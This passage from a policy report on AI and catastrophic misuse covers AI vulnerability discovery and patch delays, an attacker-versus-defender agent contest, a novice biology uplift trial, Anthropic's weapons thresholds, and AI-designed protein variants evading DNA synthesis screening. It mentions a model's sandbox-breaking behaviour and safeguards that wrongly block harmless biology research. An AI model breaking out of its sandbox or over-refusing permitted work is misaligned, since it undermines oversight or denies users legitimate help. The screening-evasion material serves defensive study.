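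Garrity also argues that the danger was overstated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. This is weak evidence. Attacks would be rare if the flaws were unimportant, but they would also be rare if the project were working, because Anthropic keeps the details private while maintainers work on a fix.

The main bottleneck is human labor. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand. Anthropic then released a scanner that maintainers can run on their own projects, which leaves them to check the results. Many maintainers are volunteers, and in May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and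 six were minor. One project is weak evidence, but these results are far from the 94% that the outside firms reported.

Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model less capable than Mythos Preview. How quickly a flaw gets fixed seems to depend more on who is responsible for the code than on how capable the model is.

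The value of the head start is disputed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic has not released the details that would let others check. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, though that test measures skill at attacking networks, which is not quite the same as skill at finding flaws.

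Early access also depends on governments, and defenders who rely on it can lose it within days. In June, Anthropic began admitting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That same month, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

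Since August, Anthropic has offered the newer Mythos 5 to business customers for scanning code. Customers see what the model finds but cannot use it directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This makes the model harder to use for attacks, although a stolen list of unpatched flaws would still be useful to attackers.

### From discovery to installation

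Finding a flaw does not by itself protect anyone. The AI model Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to encrypt their communications, but those devices were still exposed after the discovery. The flaw would have let an attacker make a fake bank site look real by forging its certificate, the digital document that proves a website is genuine.

Next, Anthropic's staff or an outside firm usually reproduces the flaw, checks that no fix exists and writes privately to the maintainers. The maintainers then have to understand the problem, write a patch, test it and release a new version. wolfSSL now has its patch, but it is a library that other companies build into their products. A router that contains wolfSSL stays vulnerable until its manufacturer adds the new version to the router's software and releases the update, and the router's owner installs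 it.

By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The 45 days give users time to install the patch before the details are published. But the patch itself is already public, so anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see which lines changed, which often reveals the flaw. A new check on the length of incoming messages, for example, suggests that the old version mishandled long ones. Releasing a patch therefore temporarily increases the risk to users who have not yet installed it.

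AI is likely to make the period between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous. In the AI Cyber Challenge, language models did well at finding flaws that code changes had introduced, and working out which flaw a patch removes takes much the same skill. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a 2017 study in which experts took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into a working attack. An organisation that installed every patch within two weeks would usually have been protected before an attack was ready. If AI cut those three weeks to one day, the same organisation would be exposed for up to 13 days.

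Most organisations are slower than that. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, according to a government survey that Murphy and Stone cite. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that Moody's, the credit-rating company, had found organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Some of the delay comes from neglect and some from caution. CrowdStrike's faulty update of 2024 showed the risk of everyone installing new software at once, and a hospital can't restart its computers whenever it likes.

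### Organisations that are slow to adopt defences

Murphy and Stone argue that much of the debate over whether AI favours attackers or defenders focuses on the wrong defenders. Google can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own code, but most companies are what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, understaff their security teams and install patches late. In the same British survey, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

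They attribute these companies' survival to a shortage of skilled attackers. Vulnerable targets were plentiful, but each attack took hours of expert work, so attackers chose the targets with the best expected return. A small firm could neglect its security and probably avoid an attack. If it was breached, much of the harm would fall on the customers whose data it lost.

Suppose an attack on a small manufacturer costs $10,000 in expert time and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $50,000. The expected return is $5,000, which is less than the cost, so the attack isn't worth making. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes worthwhile even though the manufacturer's defences are no worse. Many similar firms would become worthwhile targets at about the same time.

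Murphy and Stone add that AI will let attackers exploit flaws sooner, so a slow company that caught up with today's best defenders would still be too slow. They expect such companies to spend more on security eventually, but mostly after attacks have done a lot of damage.

Murphy and Stone's argument rests on economic reasoning and surveys from before the large AI-run campaigns, so it can explain why attacks might spread to neglected targets but not how fast. Events since then give it mixed support. The Changsha students and some Artex users had long target lists, as cheaper labour should produce. But Murphy and Stone had predicted a dramatic rise in the near future, and by September 2026 Orange Cyberdefense's count of extortion cases was growing hardly any faster than before.

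The argument is also weaker where someone else does the patching. A small firm that keeps its email and files with a large cloud provider gets that provider's repairs without doing anything. Murphy and Stone accept that some of the benefit reaches customers this way, but point out that many firms also run their own software and equipment, which the provider won't fix.

### A contest between attacking and defending agents

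*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) measured attack and defence directly in 23 matches of 15 minutes on Hack The Box, a platform for security training. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, and all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent started with full administrator access, while the attacking agent started with only its target's network address.

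The 23 matches gave 46 results for each role. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3%, a statistically significant difference. But some defenders broke the service they were patching or something else. Defenders patched a flaw and kept everything running in only 23.9% of cases, and they did both while keeping intruders out in 15.2%. Neither of these rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

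This result is weaker evidence of parity than it may appear. The strictest comparison is between 13 successful attacks and 7 complete defences, and with so few cases the test could miss a large advantage for attackers. A failed attack also doesn't always count as a complete defence. Attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, but in most of those cases the defender had patched nothing or had interrupted a service. So the 15.2% rate of complete defence does not mean that intruders got into the other 84.8% of machines.

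The contest shows that a defender's success rate depends heavily on whether the service has to stay up, as it nearly always does in a hospital or a bank. It is weaker evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders outside the contest, because fifteen minutes is short for an attack and the model is now old. The study recommends that defenders adopt open-source software like the agent system it tested, and its first two authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops that system.

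The contest also leaves out the delay in patching that worries Murphy and Stone. Its defenders could change their machines as soon as they found a flaw, without persuading a maintainer or waiting for an update. Attackers and defenders were nearly even under those conditions, but attackers could still have a large advantage against a company that takes three months to patch. Testing this would require giving the attacking agents the patch on the first day and making the defenders wait.

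## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology

An AI agent can carry out most of a cyberattack by itself because everything it needs is on a computer, but somebody has to work in a laboratory to make a biological weapon. A chatbot can tell that person what to do, but laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can make up for a lack of this knowledge. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory and let half of them use AI models.

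### Why written tests were not enough

Until early 2025, AI companies could cite written biology tests as evidence that the risk was small, because their models did worse than experts. As an example of why that argument no longer works, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, cites a written test on laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialties.

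That score is weaker evidence about novices than it seems. Experts write the questions, so the questions already include the details that matter, in the right technical terms. A novice whose experiment has gone wrong may leave out the detail that explains the failure, or may not realise that anything is wrong. Novices are also less able to spot a bad answer.

Still, AI can help novices a lot on purely written tasks. Scale Labs and its academic partners tested non-experts on written biosecurity tasks. Those with AI beat trained experts on several benchmarks and consistently beat a group with only internet search. If laboratory work were mostly about finding the right answer, AI should have made a large difference in the laboratory too.

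### How the trial worked

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran it, reports in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that most participants were science undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use AI and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions.

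The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured what the models could do, which is probably more than they would have done for an ordinary customer. The internet group had search engines, videos and read-only access to forums, and a firewall blocked AI tools.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for the laboratory work of making a virus. The organisers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. The tasks were:

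- a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid;
- a care task, which needed clean and steady handwork over a long period;
- a design task, which mixed planning on a computer with practical work;
- a production task, open only to people who had succeeded at the care task;
- a measurement task, which the organisers released late in the trial.

The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks, which were care, design and production. Both groups got goals but no instructions, and their only training was a safety course and four hours on how to use AI. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

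### Four successes against five

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The table shows the success rates and their ratio. A ratio above 1 favours AI, and the interval is the range of ratios that fits the data reasonably well.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Care | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
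| Design | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The last interval is so wide that AI might have cut the success rate to a quarter, or raised it to more than two and a half times, what it would have been without AI.

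The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. The true rate was around 6%. At that rate, Hong and colleagues calculate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled a novice's odds of success.

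The forecasters expected AI to raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. The data rule that out, because the interval for the difference runs from 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. But they also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the interval for the ratio. Their clearest mistake was about how well novices would do without AI. The ratio matters more for estimating risk, because the expected number of successful attacks rises in proportion to it. The result is good evidence that making a virus is hard for novices, but weaker evidence that AI doesn't help them.

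Some results suggest that AI does help. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, once they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that made up the last four tasks (Active Site counts 16 of 17). This is weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few extra people who start well will raise every later figure.

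The care task gives the best evidence that AI helped with practical skill. The AI group finished it about six days sooner on average, and among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group. That difference is statistically significant, but the researchers made many comparisons and did not correct for that. The task was also easier than expected. Specialists usually learn this kind of work from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without one.

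AI was least useful in the design task, even though much of that task was planning on a computer. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it, but were no better at asking for the correct ones. So part of the gap between results on written tests and in the laboratory came from factual errors rather than a lack of tacit knowledge. Newer models will probably make fewer such errors, so this part of the gap may shrink, but chatbots may remain a poor way to teach manual laboratory skills.

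The novices may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, an obvious thing to do when something in a dish looks wrong. But people who used AI more did no better at the care task, the only task with enough successes to check this. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

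### How help compounds over several steps

Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone who fails at one of them fails altogether. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises to about 17%. In this invented example, help that looks modest at each step, a factor of 1.4, makes the whole project more than five times as likely to succeed.

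One very hard step can cancel almost all of this. If one of the five steps stays at a 1% chance of success, the whole project's chance stays below 1% however much the others improve. With the other four at 70%, it is 0.24%. A step at 1% also has more room to improve, in principle a hundredfold, compared with twofold for a step at 50%. Finding the hardest step and testing whether AI helps with it is therefore a more useful way to learn how much AI adds to the risk than averaging over all five.

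Multiplying the success rates for separate tasks can also give a misleading estimate of how many people would complete them all. For the internet group, multiplying the rates for the three core tasks gives about 1%, but nearly 7% of the group completed all three. Part of the gap arises because only people who had succeeded at the care task could start the production task, so the production rate already includes success at the care task. But multiplying just the design and production rates still gives only 2%, and the rest of the gap arises because the same few people tended to succeed at every task. A group planning an attack would presumably pick its ablest members, so the average novice's results are a poor guide to what the group could do.

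Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A person who has a 50% chance at a step and can try it three times will succeed 87.5% of the time, if the tries are independent. They will complete five such steps in a row 51% of the time, compared with 3% if they get only one try at each. In practice, people often repeat the same mistake, and that may be when an adviser who can work out what went wrong is most valuable.

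### Newer models, trained people and teams

The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The laboratory work took eight weeks and the results appeared six months later. By comparison, Anthropic released three major models within about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

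METR would like such trials to run about every six months and to cover several models each. The cost seems manageable, since this trial cost $1.9 million and adding another model would not raise most of that. Finding people to run it was harder, because the trial took a team of four more than a year. Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial, but no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December.

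Nobody has run a trial of this size on people with some training. They might gain less from AI than novices because they need less help, or more because they can ask better questions and reject bad answers. For difficult work, it seems more likely that they would gain more, given how often the models misled novices in the design task. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, especially trials of whether AI helps a team to design something new. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define for something nobody has done before, and the research needs close oversight.

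Working in a team could raise success rates more than AI did. Every participant in the trial worked alone, but a real group could give each task to whoever was best at it. If five people from the internet group had worked together and needed only one success at each core task, the trial's rates imply that they would have succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with 7% for one person. The same calculation for the AI group gives 36%. Both calculations assume that the members' successes were independent and that their results could be combined. The figures are very rough, but they suggest that a few determined people working together could succeed much more often than the low individual rate implies.

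The trial also lasted only eight weeks, and a determined group could work for longer. With more time, the internet group might have caught up, which would reduce the measured benefit of AI. The AI group, which had got further through most tasks, might instead have finished more of them.

The trial left out some difficulties. Participants worked in a laboratory that someone else had equipped and stocked, so they did not face suppliers' screening of DNA orders. They also never had to combine the tasks into one project or turn the product into a weapon. The trial did not cover specialised biological design tools either. If one of the missing steps is the hardest, a trial could find that AI helps a great deal with laboratory work even though the overall risk hardly changes.

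### How Anthropic decides without an answer

Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run a trial on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the two thresholds that the company's safety policy sets for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare expert talent whose shortage Anthropic sees as the main obstacle to making new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

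Three weeks later Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its next model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across its tests. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limited how far it could replace scarce experts. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

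Anthropic treats its models as able to help novices make known weapons, even though the best trial found no significant benefit. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of a novice's odds of success, and the models it tested were more than a year older. Leaving out safeguards that turn out to be needed could also lead to an epidemic, which is much worse than biologists having to put up with needless refusals.

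The higher threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' policies, it used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an updated threshold. If ConductAtlas describes the wording correctly, the new test looks harder to meet. A model that could save a competent team a year of work, but couldn't replace the best specialist in the world, could meet the old threshold and not the new one.

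Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams used the model to plan difficult scientific projects. In a biological scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that producing the same reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

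The plans were poor. No report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team with existing expertise in the field. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research barely related to the problem or mistaking a small variation for a new idea. The exercise suggests that AI saves experts a lot of time on reading and analysis but does not yet give them a workable plan. The evidence on time saved is fairly weak, since it rests on what participants and graders thought would have happened without the model.

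Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have crossed the threshold. He also expects a sudden jump in capability with some future model, when someone finds a way around current models' failings, and he is "not convinced" that tests like these would catch it in advance.

This is worth taking seriously because the chances of success at each step multiply. If a project has four steps with a 90% chance of success and one, perhaps scientific judgement, with a 1% chance, the chance of completing it is 0.7%. If a new model raises only the weak step to 50%, the chance of completing the project becomes 33%, about fifty times higher, while the average score rises only moderately. Anthropic scores feasibility separately and looks for failures of judgement, so its tests might well detect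 a large improvement like this in the model itself. They are less likely to detect one that comes after release, when users learn to work around a model's weaknesses or build better tools on top of it. METR points out that this can take months.

Anthropic can't be sure of its tests, so it also restricts access to its models. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable, the public version, blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to the older Opus 5. Organisations that want to use Mythos for biology have to apply to a verification programme.

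These restrictions hinder a lot of harmless research. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because so many were false alarms, but kept blocking risky fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong.

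METR argues that companies should build such safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop, and they improve with use. It would accept a somewhat higher risk between trials, but only for models that a company can still restrict if a trial shows they are dangerous, which is not possible once a model's weights have been released.

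## AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders

The novices in the Cambridge trial never had to obtain dangerous DNA, one of the few steps where an outsider could stop a real attempt. Biologists often buy DNA by sending a company a sequence, a string of letters standing for units called nucleotides. The company then makes the molecule and posts it to them. Cells use DNA as instructions for building proteins, including viral proteins and many toxins. Bengio and colleagues judge that synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen.

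A protein design can't harm anyone until someone makes the molecule, so Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call DNA synthesis a "key choke point" in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. A supplier can refuse to make the DNA for a design even though anyone can copy the file around the world in seconds.

### How suppliers check an order

The supplier's software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. According to the review *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA and the proteins it encodes. The protein comparison is needed because many different DNA sequences encode the same protein. If the match is close enough, staff check who the customer is, where they work and whether the stated purpose is plausible. An order for part of a dangerous virus may be routine from a vaccine laboratory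 but alarming from a private address.

Many DNA suppliers follow a screening protocol agreed by an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack, whose company makes DNA to order, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the protocol is barely enforced. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that screens may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

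Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on the premises, so no supplier sees the sequence. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience says the makers of these machines can at least screen their buyers.

### The 2025 test of screening software

A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. Software that looks for familiar sequences could therefore miss a redesigned harmful protein. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The team, which included people from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and screening companies, used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through suppliers' screening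 software. They worked entirely on computers.

Thousands of the variants went undetected. The team treated this much like a software vulnerability, working with the makers of the screening tools on a patch, which they distributed before the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Detection improved greatly, but the patched tools still missed a small fraction of the variants, as WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports. Among the variants that seemed most likely to work, the tools missed about 3% on average.

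The study did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* also notes. Software can predict that a redesigned protein will fold into roughly the right shape, but the real protein may still not work. A later laboratory study tested this with harmless proteins. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), it found that the design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and looks unfamiliar to the patched software. This result is reassuring about the tools of 2025, but harmless proteins are an imperfect stand-in for dangerous ones.

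In the same 2026 paper, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether the patched tools could still recognise redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. They ran four tools on about 700,000 pieces from 5,505 sequences of concern and about 170,000 pieces from harmless proteins. Two tools worked well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides. A third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. At 50 nucleotides, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

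Wittmann and colleagues conclude that even a determined adversary would probably be caught. This is slightly too optimistic, because their sample contained only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole. They say that detection rates in the sample resembled those in the larger set, so the effect on the average is probably small. But the sample left out the few variants that had escaped two or more tools, which should worry a defender most. Outsiders cannot easily check the result, because the data are dangerous enough that researchers have to apply for access. Several of the authors also work for companies that sell DNA or screening software.

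Suppliers can't solve the problem by making the software more sensitive, because it would also flag more harmless orders. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 harmless orders a year and one malicious order. With a false alarm rate of 1%, its staff would have to investigate 1,000 harmless orders for each malicious one, and they would probably start approving flagged orders without checking them properly.

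If better design tools could produce working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones, comparing ordered sequences with a list of known dangerous ones would stop being useful. Wittmann and colleagues think that current tools are largely incapable of this. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents a free automated screening system, predicts that screening will block widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, while advances in protein design gradually weaken it.

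One proposal is to screen orders by predicting what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because physics and chemistry allow only a small fraction of possible sequences to work, and a model could learn what those have in common. It proposes starting with toxins, which are simpler than whole pathogens. Wittmann and colleagues report that no such system is ready for use. They also doubt that a short piece of DNA always contains enough information to reveal its purpose. If it doesn't, a supplier would need to know about the customer and their other orders.

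### How design tools differ from chatbots

These variants were designed with biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, to produce predictions or new designs. Anyone who can type a question can get advice from a chatbot, but users of design tools have usually needed to know what to ask for, how to judge the result and how to test it in a laboratory, where many designs fail.

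Chatbots may therefore increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, while design tools may increase the harm that experts could do. The second effect could be larger, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten expert groups each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of carrying out an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. If chatbots add 1,000 novices, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of carrying out the same attack, the expected toll rises by ten. If a design tool instead makes the experts' attack ten times as deadly, the expected toll rises by 90. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly helps experts or novices.

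The Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and could lead to new treatments. A virus that infects people would have to get past an immune system and spread between people, so the result is weak evidence of how soon AI could design one.

The distinction between chatbots and design tools is also becoming less clear. Bengio and colleagues describe general-purpose agents that can operate specialised tools, so less skilled users can give instructions in ordinary language. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the combined system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though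 people still had to keep the laboratory running. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much such connections help novices.

Safeguards on design tools are rare. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of these, or about 14% of the leading tools, were fully open source. The rating counted accessibility as well as dangerous capabilities, so open tools were more likely to be rated high. A second study found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools, though many of the others may be harmless enough not to need any.

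Some developers leave data on pathogens out of training, and Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use its protein-design tool AlphaProteo. But developers can't enforce such limits on an open tool, so DNA suppliers' screening of orders matters more for design tools than for closed chatbots.

### Screening law in the US, the EU and the UK

The United States has the most detailed rules. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, which replaced a framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out what it requires. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

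- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must not run any job unless a verified screening tool has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an attacker. Until now, suppliers have mostly vouched for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027.

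The main gap in the policy is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. A terrorist is unlikely to have a federal research grant, so the policy will stop one only if it leads suppliers to screen everybody. Many may do so, because it is awkward to screen some customers and not others, but a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

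*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes experts who point out other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT is concerned that the policy exempts the shortest pieces of DNA and that a supplier can't see what a customer has bought elsewhere. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or replace the many older ones. Biologists can also alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the policy real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

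A later president could also rewrite the policy, since it is not a statute. Congress is considering two bills that would go further. The Senate version, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen their orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Leaders of American DNA companies support a legal requirement, as do the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, who signed the open letter that accompanies FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies also have an interest in the requirement, because screening by suppliers would mean that somewhat less depends on their own safeguards.

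The European Union has no common requirement to screen DNA orders, and its member states have differing rules or none. The European Commission proposed a common requirement in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, and would create an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models. It was still a proposal on 7 October 2026, when a committee of Austria's upper house debated it (OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026)).

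The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* criticises the British, American, European and New Zealand efforts for relying on lists of known pathogens, the weakness that the 2025 study exposed.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules might lead foreign companies to adopt screening, even without a treaty, so that they can sell in the American market. The rules would have little effect on companies that don't want American customers.

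Screening could deter attackers before every supplier takes part. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, as Monrad, Janika and Tessa explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). It also wants to keep secret which suppliers might let an order through. Suppose exactly 80% screened and caught every dangerous order. An attacker who chose suppliers at random would have four orders flagged, on average, before one got through, while an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would have none flagged. Flagging an order helps only if somebody acts on it, so the American requirement to report flagged orders is one of the more useful parts of the new policy.

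### Detection, vaccines and clean air

Screening does nothing against a natural outbreak or an attacker who gets past it. Gronvall considers it only one of many measures and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals.

Early detection matters because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If cases double every week, an outbreak detected four weeks earlier would be one-sixteenth the size. AI can speed up the analysis of samples. For example, Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reports that the startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. But health workers still have to collect the samples, and officials have to respond to the results. AI could also make detection harder. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* warns that design tools could produce toxin variants that current tests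 miss.

AI helps most with the design of vaccines and treatments. The same paper notes that researchers have already designed proteins that bind to influenza viruses and to the virus that causes Covid-19, and that these proteins could become drugs. But design was already the quickest step in developing them. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December, so instant design would have saved only a few days.

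Trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time. AI may help choose better candidates and find volunteers, but researchers still have to wait to see who falls ill and who has side effects. Factories take even longer to build, so the capacity has to exist before the outbreak. CFG, a European think tank, has asked the EU to use the Biotech Act to set up a network of manufacturing facilities for this purpose. Health services then have to deliver the doses and persuade people to take them.

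Governments can prepare other defences without knowing which pathogen is coming. Bengio and colleagues mention antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and measures to reduce the spread of disease indoors. Good masks, ventilation and air filters protect against most airborne pathogens, including ones no laboratory has yet identified. AI does little to speed these up, because most of the work is paying for the equipment, making it and installing it in millions of buildings. But a filter removes a redesigned virus from the air about as well as a natural one, so better design tools would weaken this defence much less than they would weaken screening.

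## Chemical and nuclear weapons

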